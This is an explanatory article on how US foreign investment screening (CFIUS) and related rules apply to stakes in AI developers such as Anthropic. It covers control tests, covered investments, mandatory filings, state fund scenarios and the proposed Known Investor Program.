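# Foreign investment screening of AI developers

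## What investment screening is and why it reaches AI developers

Investment screening is a government's review of foreign purchases of companies, or stakes in them, for national security risks. The reviewing body can approve a purchase, attach conditions to it or block it. In the United States, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of several government departments led by the Treasury, conducts these reviews. The United Kingdom, the European Union and China have their own systems. The older American cases mostly involve aerospace suppliers, ports and chip makers. Screening now also reaches companies that train large AI models, because a foreign government could gain a lot from what these companies hold and because they raise so much money that their investors include foreign governments.

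Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. The filing includes $417 billion of future compute and infrastructure leases, according to *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion in hand. Revenue may cover much of that gap, since Mowshowitz reports that cash flow was positive in the first half of 2026, but a company with commitments this large has good reason to keep taking outside capital.

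Some of that capital belongs to foreign states. MoneyWeek's *Anthropic kicks off its IPO process* names GIC as a co-leader of a $65 billion funding round that valued Anthropic at $965 billion. GIC (2026) says it manages Singapore's foreign reserves. Abu Dhabi also owns a stake in Anthropic, as Biddle (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, which sharply criticizes the arrangement.

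### What a stake brings

An investor who buys shares in a company may get votes, a role on its board, information and a financial return. Most investors buy for the financial return. Shares usually carry votes, which shareholders use to elect directors and to approve large steps such as a merger. A big investor may also negotiate a seat on the board, which appoints the chief executive and oversees the main decisions, or the right to send an observer, who sits in the meetings without voting. Directors and observers see internal papers, and some investors get further information by contract, such as accounts, plans and occasionally technical briefings.

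A company can hand these out separately. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of share for the company once it lists:

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Buyers in the public offering, among others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires them | Same as Class A |
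| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest | Elects and removes a majority of the board | None |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

A foreign fund that bought every Class A share in Anthropic would hold a huge financial interest, but the founders could still outvote it in any general vote, and it would have no part in choosing the majority of directors, whom the trust selects. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust, but that would give outside investors no additional power. Votes and board seats alone would therefore give a foreign shareholder very little power over the company.

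It is easier to tell from a share class whether an investor can vote than how much information it can get. Anthropic's Class N shares carry no vote, but most of their holders are the company's business partners, and a large supplier or customer may see more of a developer's work than a voting shareholder does.

### What a government fears

The most concrete worry is about model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Developers spend heavily to produce them, but they are stored as a file. Anyone who copies the file and has enough computers can run the model without the safeguards the developer placed around it. A government can force an investor to sell its shares afterwards, but it cannot undo the copying.

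Methods are even easier to transfer. An engineer or a board observer can remember how the developer prepares its data, which experiments failed, and how it got a difficult training run to work. A rival who learns these things may save months. China, like the United States, worries about losing such knowledge. It blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that presented itself as Singapore-based. RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, explained the decision partly by Beijing's concern that Chinese-origin AI know-how would leave Chinese control.

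Influence is also a concern, and the hardest of these to define. Developers decide how long to test a model before release, which uses to refuse, and which governments may buy access. A shareholder with a vote or a board seat can put pressure on those decisions, and a foreign state may have reasons to do so that are unrelated to profit. It might want an early release, or a version of the model for its own security services.

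In its annual report for 2025, CFIUS cites the US intelligence agencies' judgment that foreign governments are "extremely likely" to use a range of methods to collect critical American technology. It names China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and adds that countries with closer ties to the United States have also spied for technology. This judgment concerns espionage in general, with most of the emphasis on hacking. CFIUS offers no public summary of whether any country has a coordinated strategy of buying American companies in critical technologies, because the agencies' assessment is classified. The public evidence therefore gives good grounds to think that foreign states want what AI developers have, but leaves open whether they would invest in those developers to get it.

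### The US committee and its history

Nine officials make up CFIUS: the heads of the Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, Commerce, Defense, State and Energy departments, the US Trade Representative, and the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The Treasury Secretary chairs the committee. The Director of National Intelligence has no vote but supplies a threat analysis, and five White House offices may observe. In 2025 the Treasury also set up an in-house technical branch of scientists, engineers and data specialists to work on cases, which seems sensible when the asset under review is a neural network.

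President Ford created the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States by executive order in 1975, at first mainly to study foreign investment. In 1988, Congress passed the Exon–Florio amendment, which let the President block foreign acquisitions. Congress was worried about Japanese purchases of defence-related firms, particularly Fujitsu's attempt to buy Fairchild Semiconductor. In 2007, after a dispute over a United Arab Emirates company's plan to take over commercial operations at six US ports, Congress established the committee in statute. The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018 extended review beyond deals that give a foreigner control of a US business, to some non-controlling stakes in businesses that deal in critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The Congressional Research Service (2020) observed that efforts to amend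 the law have generally followed one specific deal that raised alarm.

CFIUS can review a deal that would give a foreign buyer control of an American AI developer, as it could for a US business in any other sector. Under this law, control means the power to decide important matters of a company, whether or not anyone uses that power. Whether CFIUS can review a smaller stake depends on legal tests about the developer's technology and the investor's rights.

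### How a deal goes through review

Most filings are voluntary. Filing is mandatory mainly for deals in which a foreign government takes a substantial interest in one of the sensitive businesses just described, and for certain deals in which the business makes a critical technology subject to export controls.

The parties can choose a short form, the declaration, which gives CFIUS a 30-day assessment period. At the end of it the committee has four options:

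- clear the deal;
- ask for a full filing;
- open a review on its own initiative;
- tell the parties that it cannot reach a conclusion from a declaration alone, in which case they may file in full.

CFIUS cleared 92 of 140 declarations in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026).

The full filing, called a notice, starts a review of up to 45 days once Treasury staff accept it as complete. If concerns remain, an investigation of up to 45 more days follows, and in extraordinary circumstances the Treasury can add another 15. A deal that would put a foreign government in control also goes to investigation unless the committee finds it will not harm national security. Over half of the 207 notices in 2025 went to investigation.

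CFIUS cannot itself prohibit a deal. If it sees a risk that no conditions would resolve, it can refer the case to the President, who has 15 days to decide and must announce the decision publicly. To block the deal, the President must find credible evidence that the foreign investor might act in a way that threatens national security, and must also find that no other law gives adequate power to deal with the threat. The second requirement makes investment review a fallback, so the President cannot use it to stop a purchase if, for example, export controls already cover the danger adequately.

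The full process is supposed to take at most 105 days, or 120 with the extension, but it can take much longer because parties who run out of time withdraw their notices and file again. Parties withdrew 61 notices from 2025, nearly all during the investigation stage, and refiled 51 of them. Lapses in government funding also paused the deadlines that year for more than 120 days in total.

Presidents have prohibited only 11 deals, the first in 1990, and two of those orders never took effect. Four of the 11 targets were in semiconductors, and none developed AI models. That count understates the committee's influence. Parties dropped seven deals notified in 2025 after CFIUS either found no conditions that would resolve the risk or proposed conditions they would not accept, and it adopted conditions for 25 notices.

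Parties have a strong incentive to file because clearance gives them a safe harbour. Once CFIUS has cleared a transaction, neither CFIUS nor the President will review it again, with narrow exceptions such as a material misstatement in the filing or a material breach of the conditions. If nobody files, CFIUS can open a review years later and seek a forced sale.

The safe harbour protects a transaction as it stood when it was cleared. An investor who gets clearance for a minority stake and later buys control has made a second transaction, which the first clearance does not cover. But if the investor simply holds its stake while the company grows, the clearance stands, and CFIUS makes no exception for a company that has become more important. This is awkward when the company is an AI developer, because a small laboratory can become one of the most valuable companies in the world within a few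 years, with far more capable models, and the original clearance will still bind officials.

### Why the public record is nearly empty

Public records usually don't show whether CFIUS looked at a particular stake in an AI developer, and their silence doesn't mean that no review took place. Section 721 of the Defense Production Act, the statute under which the committee works, forbids it to publish what parties file. CFIUS applies the rule to the existence of a filing and to a case's status, outcome and any conditions. Confidentiality continues after the case ends and also covers withdrawn and rejected filings. Under the regulations as reproduced by CustomsMobile, disclosure is subject to the Defense Production Act's provisions on fines and imprisonment.

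The committee argues that it needs confidentiality because it relies on companies coming forward before they close a deal, and fewer would do so if a filing could leak and scare off other investors or customers. Outsiders therefore see a skewed sample of cases, since the President has to announce a prohibition but nobody has to announce a clearance. The law does not require the companies themselves to stay silent. If a foreign fund's stake in a developer went through review, either the fund or the developer can say so.

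CFIUS does not name companies in its annual statistics, so readers cannot tell from them whether it reviewed or approved a particular foreign stake in an AI developer, such as the Abu Dhabi holding in Anthropic. The statistics show 61 notices from investors in the United Arab Emirates between 2023 and 2025, including 42 for businesses in finance, information and services. They show 43 from investors in Singapore, including 34 in the same group of industries. Some foreign stakes go unfiled. In 2025 the committee identified thousands of potential deals that nobody had notified, looked into 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and asked for a filing in nine.

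The absence of a foreign investor is also poor evidence of what CFIUS did, because companies may exclude investors for other reasons, including export law. SpaceX, which develops AI as well as rockets, shut investors in China and Hong Kong out of its June 2026 share offering, and The Business Times (2026), in *China investors being shut out as some American AI firms*, reported that OpenAI was likely to do the same. People familiar with the matter attributed SpaceX's decision to internal guidance on arms export rules, according to OODA Loop, in *Chinese, HK Investors Banned From SpaceX IPO on Security Grounds*. Export law can also apply directly to a model, whoever owns the company. The Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's latest models that same month, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.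 It had lifted them by early July, according to the Chinese outlet iFeng (2026), in *OpenAI提议美政府持股引发关注 Anthropic被曝尚未进行类似讨论*.

People who agree on how investment screening works still disagree about what to do with it. Some think existing US review is enough, because since 2018 it has covered minority stakes that bring real access or a say in decisions. Others want faster approval for capital from allies and the Gulf, arguing that developers need the money and officials should spend their time on hostile buyers. A more worried group wants review to extend to investors who have no formal rights but whose money a developer cannot easily do without. Others would focus on other laws, above all export controls, because these can restrict who receives a model's weights regardless of who owns the shares.

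## The view that US review already reaches stakes without control

The best case for leaving US investment review as it stands comes from the wording of its regulations. In certain sensitive businesses, CFIUS can review a foreign stake of any size if the investor gets technical information, a place in the boardroom or a say in important decisions. The committee has jurisdiction even if the investor never uses these rights, and a chance to give advice counts as a say. A foreign government that wanted to use an investment to obtain a developer's methods or influence its decisions would normally need at least one of these rights. If that is right, the stakes CFIUS can't review mostly give their owners little beyond a share of the profits.

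This works well for a company that makes missile parts, which is plainly one of the sensitive businesses. AI developers are a harder case. Some probably qualify because of what users tell their chatbots, but that is an odd basis for protecting model weights, and it provides only part of the protection.

### Control without a majority

The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 800.208 Control* defines control broadly, as the power to decide a company's important matters. That power can come from a majority of the votes, a dominant minority, board seats, a special share, a contract, or an informal arrangement among shareholders to act together. The section lists ten kinds of important matter, including several that a foreign government might want from an AI developer: moving or closing research facilities, ending significant contracts, setting the policy for handling secret technical information,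 and hiring or dismissing staff who have access to sensitive technology.

Control does not require a minimum shareholding. In one of the official examples, a foreign private equity fund gains control of a company by buying 7% of its voting shares along with the right to terminate its significant contracts. In another, a 9% shareholder has control because it can veto the dismissal of senior executives. A shareholder who could cancel an AI developer's main computing contracts would therefore control the developer. But a foreign investor with 13% of the shares, one of seven board seats and only the standard protections for minority shareholders does not have control. Those protections include a veto over the sale of substantially all the company's assets and the right to buy new shares to avoid dilution.

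Investors can't easily avoid review by promising not to use their power. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 800.301 Transactions that are covered control transactions* gives the example of a foreign company that buys half the votes in a US business and agrees not to exercise them for ten years. CFIUS can still review the purchase. But a 20% holder who signs an irrevocable agreement that completely rules out control does not have control.

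When the Treasury was writing the current rules, commenters complained that this definition set too low a threshold for control and discouraged foreign investment. The Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020) explains that officials kept the definition because Congress had given no direction to narrow it.

### Three rights that bring a smaller stake under review

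Below the level of control, CFIUS can review a "covered investment". This is a non-controlling foreign stake in a TID US business, the regulations' name for one of the technology, infrastructure or data businesses that Congress singled out in 2018. The stake must also bring the investor at least one of three things, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 800.211 Covered investment*:

- access to material nonpublic technical information in the company's possession;
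- a seat on the board, an observer's place, or the right to nominate someone to the board;
- involvement, other than by voting shares, in substantive decisions about critical technologies, critical infrastructure or the sensitive personal data of US citizens.

The size of the stake does not matter here either. Commenters asked the Treasury to exempt deals below some minimum value, and it refused.

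For a technology company, technical information is information that the public cannot get and that is necessary to design, develop, test or make a critical technology. The Code of Federal Regulations includes processes, techniques and methods in this but leaves out financial results. In one example, a foreign investor takes 4% of a company that services an oil pipeline's control system, and the stake comes under review because the investor gets access to the system's source code. In another, a foreign fund takes 5% of a technology company, which agrees to tell the fund when it completes a prototype but gives no technical details, so the stake does not come under review. By analogy, an AI developer could tell a foreign shareholder that a training run had finished, but a briefing on how its engineers got the run to work could bring the stake under review if the model is a critical technology.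 The Treasury Department added that a right of access counts from the moment the investor has it, even if the investor never uses it.

A 4% stake with the right to send an observer to board meetings is a covered investment, and CFIUS doesn't have to show that the observer would learn anything sensitive.

Involvement in decisions is the broadest of the three. The Code of Federal Regulations defines it as the "right or ability to participate", whether or not the investor uses it, and includes giving advice to a decision-maker or input into a final decision. The decisions can concern research budgets, strategic partnerships, cyber security or who gets access to a critical technology. An investor with 4% of a company and a right to be consulted on how the company licenses a critical technology has made a covered investment. The word "ability" might also cover an investor whom the company consults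 without being contractually required to. But ordinary voting is exempt, so a foreign shareholder can vote on the same matters as other shareholders without triggering this test.

None of the three requires voting shares. Anthropic's Class N shares could still be part of a covered investment if Anthropic is a TID US business and a foreign business partner received technical access along with the shares. But the investor must acquire equity, or something convertible into equity. A foreign supplier that holds no shares and has no right to acquire any has not made an investment, however much it learns about the developer's work. A partner that holds shares but gets its technical access under a separate supply contract is a harder case, because its lawyers could argue that the access does not come from the investment.

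Governments, nationals and suitably owned companies of a few "excepted" countries are exempt from the rule on covered investments, though not from the rule on control. In 2020 CFIUS chose Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom as the first excepted countries, citing their close intelligence-sharing and defence-industry ties with the United States. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates were not on that first list.

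The regulations also cover investors who gain rights after they invest. If a foreign company takes 10% of a TID US business with no special rights, and the business later lets it appoint a director, CFIUS can review that change even though the investor has bought no more shares. CFIUS can also review arrangements designed to evade the law, such as a foreigner giving money to a US citizen to buy shares on the foreigner's behalf.

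These provisions depend on the rights an investor gains, so an investor whose rights stay the same can keep buying without making another covered investment. In one example, CFIUS has cleared a foreign company's 4% stake with an observer seat. A year later the company buys another 5% with no new rights, and the second purchase is not a covered investment.

### Whether an AI developer is a TID US business

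For stakes without control, the points above apply only if the developer is a TID US business. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a company qualifies if it develops or makes at least one critical technology, performs certain functions for critical infrastructure, or maintains or collects sensitive personal data of US citizens.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 800.215 Critical technologies* defines the technologies CFIUS treats as critical by referring to lists that other agencies keep under other laws: the list of military items, parts of the Commerce Control List, certain nuclear items, dangerous pathogens and toxins, and "emerging and foundational technologies" that the Commerce Department controls under a 2018 statute. A model is a critical technology only if it falls under one of these categories, however powerful it is. Export law determines whether model weights do. Restrictions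 in June 2026 barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026), but did not necessarily put the models on a control list.

A developer could also qualify as a TID US business through something other than its models, since a single critical technology is enough. It qualifies if it designs its own advanced chips and those chips are on a control list. Buying controlled chips and running them in a data centre probably doesn't count. In a similar example in the regulations, a company does not qualify when it buys a controlled component, checks that it fits, and builds it into a product that is not itself controlled.

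Infrastructure looks less promising because the examples involve ports, pipelines, internet exchange points and the control systems of water utilities, and training a model doesn't resemble running any of these.

That leaves sensitive personal data. The definition in the Code of Federal Regulations covers private emails, messages and chats only if they are between users of a product and helping people communicate with each other is a primary purpose of that product. Chatbot users write about almost everything, but a conversation between one person and a model meets neither condition. A developer that also runs a messaging service or a social network would easily meet both.

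A chatbot company is more likely to qualify through health data. The definition covers identifiable data about a person's physical, mental or psychological condition, and people often describe their symptoms to a chatbot while logged in to an account that carries their name or email address. The company generally has to hold data in the sensitive categories on more than one million people at some point in the previous twelve months. A chatbot with 50 million account holders would meet that threshold if just over one in 50 had discussed a medical condition. The count combines people across categories, so a company with health data on 700,000 people and data on the financial distress of another 400,000 also qualifies. The data counts even if the company stores the conversations on another company's servers.

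The million-person threshold does not apply to a company that tailors its products to a US agency with national security responsibilities, or markets them to the agency's staff. Offering a discount to uniformed military personnel and advertising how useful the product is to them meets this test, but a general discount for public employees does not. A developer that builds a version of its model for an intelligence agency would therefore need far less personal data to qualify.

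A developer with a popular consumer chatbot is most likely a TID US business. The rules have no exception for health data that a company collects by accident. The Treasury Department defended the threshold partly because it would spare companies that "incidentally collect or maintain data on a small number of individuals", which suggests that accidental collection from a very large number does count. This reading can be disputed, because the rules date from 2020, before today's chatbots, and none of their examples involves one. A developer's lawyers could also argue that a remark about migraines in a conversation is different from a medical record. The Treasury expects the parties to a deal to make the initial judgment about whether it falls under the rules.

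A laboratory that has no product yet may have valuable methods and a large valuation without holding sensitive personal data such as medical histories. Unless it has a demonstrated plan to gather such data on more than a million people, or tailors its work to the security agencies, it probably cannot qualify through its data and would have to qualify through its technology. If it does not qualify, CFIUS could review a foreign purchase of control but not a small stake with a board seat.

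Even a chatbot company that qualifies as a TID US business through personal data is only partly protected. A board or observer seat triggers review at any TID US business, but access to technical information does so only if the information concerns a critical technology or critical infrastructure. If the developer's models are not a critical technology, its training methods are not "technical information" in the legal sense. A foreign shareholder with no board seat and no say over users' data could then receive a detailed briefing on those methods without making a covered investment. Similarly, the rule on decisions would cover a say in how the company stores its users' conversations, but would cover a say in when it releases a model only if the model were a critical technology.

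This seems to me the most serious weakness in the argument that existing rules are enough.

A foreign rival would most like to learn a developer's methods, and whether review protects those methods depends on lists that CFIUS does not write.

Adding models to those lists would help mainly with future deals. If the Commerce Department controlled them as an emerging technology, the new listing would not turn a stake that an investor had already bought into a covered investment. CFIUS could act if the investor later obtained new rights.

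### Money that arrives through a fund

Many investors buy into private companies through funds. A general partner manages the fund and chooses its investments, while limited partners supply most of the money. Large limited partners often sit on an advisory board, and without some clarification it would be unclear whether a foreign one had thereby made a covered investment in every sensitive company the fund owned. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 800.307 Specific clarification for investment funds* allows the advisory seat if the arrangement meets six conditions:

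- a general partner or equivalent manages the fund exclusively;
- the general partner is not a foreign person;
- the advisory board cannot control the fund's investment decisions, or the general partner's decisions about the companies it invests in;
- the foreign investor cannot control the fund in some other way, for example by dismissing the general partner on its own;
- the advisory seat does not give the investor material nonpublic technical information;
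- the investment brings none of the three rights that define a covered investment.

The conditions do not include how much of the money comes from abroad. In one example from the definition of control, two limited partners each hold 49% of a partnership, but only the general partner has control, because it makes all the decisions despite holding just 2%. If the limited partners could veto major investments and choose who represents the partnership on company boards, they would have control too.

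A fund that fails one of the conditions is not automatically covered, but the Treasury has said that CFIUS would then look at the facts. The rule is mostly sensible, since a limited partner who learns nothing and decides nothing is in much the same position as any other passive investor. But it relies heavily on the general partner, who may hold a board seat at the developer and also wants the foreign investor's money for the next fund.

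### When filing is compulsory

CFIUS can have jurisdiction over a deal that nobody has to report. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations* sets two tests for compulsory filing. If a deal meets either one, the parties must file a declaration, or a full notice if they prefer, at least 30 days before closing.

One test applies when a foreign investor acquires at least 25% of the votes in a TID US business and a single foreign state, other than an excepted country, holds at least 49% of the votes in that investor. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 800.244 Substantial interest* explains how to calculate the state's interest through a chain of companies. If a state owns 75% of a parent company, which owns 51% of the investor, the state's interest in the investor counts as 75%. If the parent owns only 49%, the percentages are multiplied, and the state's interest is 36.75%,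 below the 49% threshold. For a fund with a general partner, only the state's share of the general partner matters.

In practice, a state's investment in a large AI developer is unlikely to meet this test. A 25% stake in Anthropic would cost about $241 billion at the $965 billion valuation of its funding round. The test counts votes, and Anthropic's founders will hold 50.1% of them on general matters once the company lists, so a state fund might need about half of the remaining votes to reach 25%. Commenters asked the Treasury how to calculate a voting interest when different shares carry different votes, and it declined to change the definition.

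The other test concerns export licences and has no minimum stake. The parties must file if the US company would need a US licence to export its critical technology to the investor and the investor is getting control or one of the three rights. They must also check whether exporting to anyone who holds 25% or more of the investor's votes would need a licence. A buyer can therefore have to file even if exports to its own country need no licence, because exports to a large shareholder's country do. Only a few exceptions to the licensing rules remove the duty to file, but the test has its own exemptions for some funds and for companies already under approved security arrangements.

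Two of the examples printed with the section still refer to an older version of this test, which used a list of industries. The operative text no longer uses that list, and under the Treasury's rules of construction the examples do not change the text's meaning.

The export-licence test applies only to critical technologies. A developer that qualifies solely through its users' personal data can give a foreign state fund an observer seat without either party having to tell CFIUS, as long as the fund holds less than 25% of the votes.

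### A state fund buys 4% of a developer

Suppose a fund wholly owned by the government of a non-excepted country buys 4% of the voting shares in an American AI developer. At Anthropic's $965 billion valuation, this would cost about $38.6 billion. How US review applies to the purchase depends on what comes with the shares and on whether and why the developer counts as a TID US business.

| How the state fund invests | Can CFIUS review the stake? | Is filing compulsory? |
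| --- | --- | --- |
| Directly, as a passive investor with no special rights | No | No |
| Directly, with an observer seat, in a developer whose critical technology would need a licence for export to the fund | Yes | Yes |
| Directly, with an observer seat, in a developer that qualifies only through personal data | Yes | No |
| Directly, with an observer seat, in a developer that is not a TID US business | No | No |
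| As a limited partner in a US-managed fund that meets the six conditions | No | No |

Without special rights, the state fund has only votes and a financial return. It lacks control because it cannot decide important matters, and it has none of the three rights that would make its stake a covered investment. The result is the same whether or not the investor is a government.

The observer seat lets CFIUS review the stake in any TID US business. Filing is compulsory only under the export-licence test, because a 4% stake is far below the 25% threshold in the foreign-government test. Where filing is voluntary, the parties may still file to get the safe harbour. If they don't, CFIUS has to find the deal itself.

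Now suppose the state puts the same money into an American venture fund, which buys the 4%. The general partner is American and makes every decision, and the state sits on the fund's advisory board. The state has not made a covered investment. If the fund is not a foreign person, it can take a board seat at the developer without bringing the deal under review. But if the general partner passes technical information about a critical technology to the state, the state's indirect stake becomes a covered investment. Filing is then compulsory if the export-licence test applies, even though the fund has nothing to file. If the developer qualifies only because of personal data, passing on its training methods would not make the stake a covered investment, although export law might separately restrict the transfer.

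### Passive stakes of any value

A foreign state that wants only a financial return can invest tens of billions of dollars in an AI developer, and CFIUS has no power to review the purchase. The Code of Federal Regulations excludes a passive holding of up to 10% of the votes from control review "regardless of the dollar value". At Anthropic's valuation, a 10% holding would be worth $96.5 billion. Above 10%, this automatic exclusion ends, but CFIUS would still need to find that the stake could give the investor control. The rule on covered investments leaves out passive stakes of any size.

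Whether an investor counts as passive depends partly on its conduct. It must not intend to exercise control, must have no purpose other than passive investment, and must do nothing inconsistent with that purpose. A state fund that began pressing a developer to release a model early could lose its passive status. To have jurisdiction, CFIUS would still have to show that the fund could control the developer or that its investment came with one of the three rights.

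Defenders of the current rules can reasonably answer that passive stakes should be exempt from review. A passive shareholder has no access to the weights, learns no secret methods and can be outvoted. Reviewing every such purchase would also be impractical once a developer's shares trade on an exchange, where foreign funds buy and sell them every day. In one example in the regulations, a foreign company buys 7% of a TID US business on the open market as a passive investment, and CFIUS has no jurisdiction over the purchase.

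The answer is convincing for a shareholder the company could easily replace, but weaker for one that has supplied tens of billions of dollars to a developer that will soon need more. Such an investor can decide whether to take part in the next funding round, and the regulations do not list that choice among the rights that trigger a review.

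## The view that capital from allies and the Gulf should be cleared faster

AI developers need more money than most private investors can supply, and some foreign governments have plenty of it. AI companies raised a record $416.6 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly twice what they raised in all of 2025, according to Ya Libnan's *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026). MGX, a technology investor that Abu Dhabi launched, closed a $49 billion AI fund in early July.

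The Trump administration wants CFIUS to clear investors from allied and Gulf countries faster. It argues that allied capital helps keep AI development in the United States and that most foreign deals are safe. Supporters add that slow review sends money to other countries, and that delay does harm even when CFIUS eventually approves the deal. A developer may well prefer an investor who can close next week to one who might need three months.

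CFIUS's record supports the claim that most of this money is harmless. It approved more than 90% of the deals it reviewed over the past five years, and about 70% in the first phase, according to the Treasury Department's *Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026). Approval doesn't quite prove that a deal is harmless, because CFIUS cleared some deals, including 15 of the 2025 notices, only after the parties signed mitigation agreements, which are binding conditions meant to limit the risk.

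The remaining deals do face delays. Notices from 2025 that closed in the investigation stage took a median of 91 days, against 45 for those that closed in the review stage, excluding days when a lapse in government funding paused the deadlines. But some of the delay comes from the deals themselves. According to CFIUS, in most cases where parties withdrew a notice from that year, it had already told them of a national security risk and they wanted more time to consider CFIUS's terms. Vetting the investor in advance would probably not have helped them much.

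There is less evidence that review drives money away. New foreign direct investment in the United States rose by $76.8 billion to $232.2 billion in 2025, the year of the long pauses in CFIUS deadlines, according to official figures reported by The National. That total covers every industry, so it could have risen even if investors gave up on some AI deals. MGX can also invest elsewhere. It plans up to 3 gigawatts of computing capacity in France with the AI developer Mistral and the public investment bank Bpifrance, according to Varghese in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*. But MGX also invested in three American AI developers in 2026, so American review has not obviously deterred it.

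### The America First Investment Policy

In *America First Investment Policy* (The White House, 2025), a memorandum dated February 21, President Trump told the Treasury and other departments to create a "fast-track" process, based on objective standards, for investors from chosen allied and partner countries. It would cover investments in American businesses in advanced technology and other important areas. Trump wanted AI in particular "built, created, and grown right here in the United States", and noted that some partners have enormous sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds).

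The offer depends on investors' relations with American adversaries. Restrictions on investors' access to sensitive businesses will ease "in proportion to their verifiable distance and independence" from the investment and technology-gathering practices of China and other adversaries. Investors on the fast track must also avoid partnering with these adversaries, which are China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Venezuelan government of Nicolás Maduro, who has since lost power.

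A Gulf fund can meet this condition even if its home country is not a democracy and has no formal defence treaty with the US, but it has to show that it isn't a route to China. Trump warned in the same memorandum that China often invests through partner companies and investment funds in third countries.

The policy points towards tighter control of Chinese investors. Trump promised to use CFIUS to keep them out of American technology and other strategic industries. He also wanted to work with Congress to give CFIUS more power over new operations that foreigners build rather than buy, and to widen the range of "emerging and foundational" technologies it can address. A wider range could matter a great deal to AI developers if it brought their training methods within the rule on technical access.

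Trump still welcomes passive stakes from "all foreign persons". He described these stakes as holdings with no votes, governance rights, influence on management or access to private technical information. This definition is narrower than the one in the CFIUS regulations, which let an investor hold some voting shares and still count as passive. Read literally, "all foreign persons" includes Chinese investors, which fits poorly with the promise to keep them out of technology.

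Trump instructed officials to use fewer open-ended mitigation agreements for investors from adversary countries and to put more resources into helping investments from partner countries. Supporters sometimes argue that a fast track would instead free officials to examine hostile buyers, which may happen.

A presidential memorandum cannot change a statute, and Trump told departments to carry this one out within existing law. Congress set the deadlines and legal tests for the review process, so the Treasury has had to build the fast track within them.

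### How the Known Investor Program would work

The result is the Known Investor Program, under which CFIUS would vet frequent foreign investors before they file a deal. The Treasury announced it in May 2025 and began a pilot that year with a sample of frequent filers from different countries. It published answers to common questions in January 2026, as the law firm Gibson Dunn (2026) recounts, and the following month it asked the public for comments on a detailed proposal. In September 2026 Chris Pilkerton, the Treasury official responsible for investment security, told The National that the pilot was still running and that the full program should start early in 2027. Its final rules may differ from the proposal, which works as follows:

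1. The investor tests itself against 15 eligibility criteria. CFIUS will not advise it on whether it passes.
2. If it passes, it completes a long questionnaire about its owners, managers, funds, investments and legal record.
3. It discloses its ties to adversary countries and certifies that all its answers are accurate and complete.
4. CFIUS studies the answers, which remain confidential, before the investor has a deal to file.
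5. When the investor does have a deal, it files in the usual way and CFIUS reviews that deal.

Only investors that regularly submit deals to CFIUS qualify for the program. An investor must have submitted at least three separate deals in the past three years and expect to submit another within 12 months. CFIUS must have cleared at least one of the past deals, or told the parties that it could not reach a conclusion from a declaration. An investor is ineligible if CFIUS has notified it in writing in the past five years of a material misstatement or a material breach of CFIUS's conditions.

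Most of the other criteria deal with adversary countries:

| Tie to an adversary country | When it disqualifies the investor |
| --- | --- |
| Base | The investor or its parent has its headquarters or main place of business there |
| Government ownership | That country's government holds more than 10% or can appoint a director |
| Private ownership | A company based there, or one of its nationals, holds more than 25% |
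| Leadership | Any director or officer is a national of the country or works mainly from there |
| Staff | More than half of the employees are there |
| Factories and laboratories | All the investor's factories, or all its research sites, are there |
| Suppliers | The investor knowingly uses or resells equipment from companies on certain US restriction lists |

Some of these tests are strict. A single Chinese national among the senior vice presidents would disqualify a fund, and so would office equipment from a listed Chinese manufacturer. The thresholds for staff and factories are much looser. An investor could have 45% of its employees in China and still qualify, if it met the other tests.

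The questionnaire would give CFIUS information that is hard to get from outside. An investor would have to name everyone who owns more than 5% of it, directly or indirectly, identify its limited partners, and describe how its representatives on company boards pass information to their colleagues. It would also list the veto rights it normally asks for in American companies and how often it has used them in the past five years. For a fund with stakes in AI developers, the answers about board representatives could be the most revealing, because they would show who in the fund's home country receives what a board observer learns about a developer.

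CFIUS also wants to know about increases in a fund's ownership or rights after an earlier clearance. Disclosing them would not by itself reopen a cleared deal, but it could help CFIUS find a later step it has the power to review.

The investor would disclose its partners in adversary countries for any investment where it holds at least 10%, its current portfolio there, and its planned purchases over the next two years. It would also disclose its expected growth there over five years, any subsidies from an adversary government, and anything it sells to such a government. CFIUS has not decided how often investors would have to update these answers, which matters for a fund that buys and sells companies every month.

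The law firm Pillsbury points out that all this goes well beyond a normal filing. Sidley, another law firm, doubted in *U.S. Treasury Publishes Its Proposal* (2026) whether the benefits would justify the effort, since the Treasury had promised neither shorter reviews nor fewer questions.

### What would get faster

CFIUS examines both the parties and the terms of every deal. Pilkerton explained that the program saves time because CFIUS can concentrate on the terms if it already knows the foreign investor. He also told The National that the program would not "formally change the timetable".

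So any time saved would have to come from finishing earlier within the existing stages. Arnold & Porter's *Treasury Department Provides Additional Information & Requests Feedback* (2026) expects that fewer cases would need to go beyond the first stage. Going by the 2025 medians, a deal that avoided an investigation would close about 46 days sooner. A state fund that wants control of a company has less reason to expect that saving, because its deal goes to investigation by default.

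The program leaves the rest of the law unchanged, including which stakes CFIUS can review, when filing is required, and when the President can block a purchase. The Treasury also said that known investors are not guaranteed approval.

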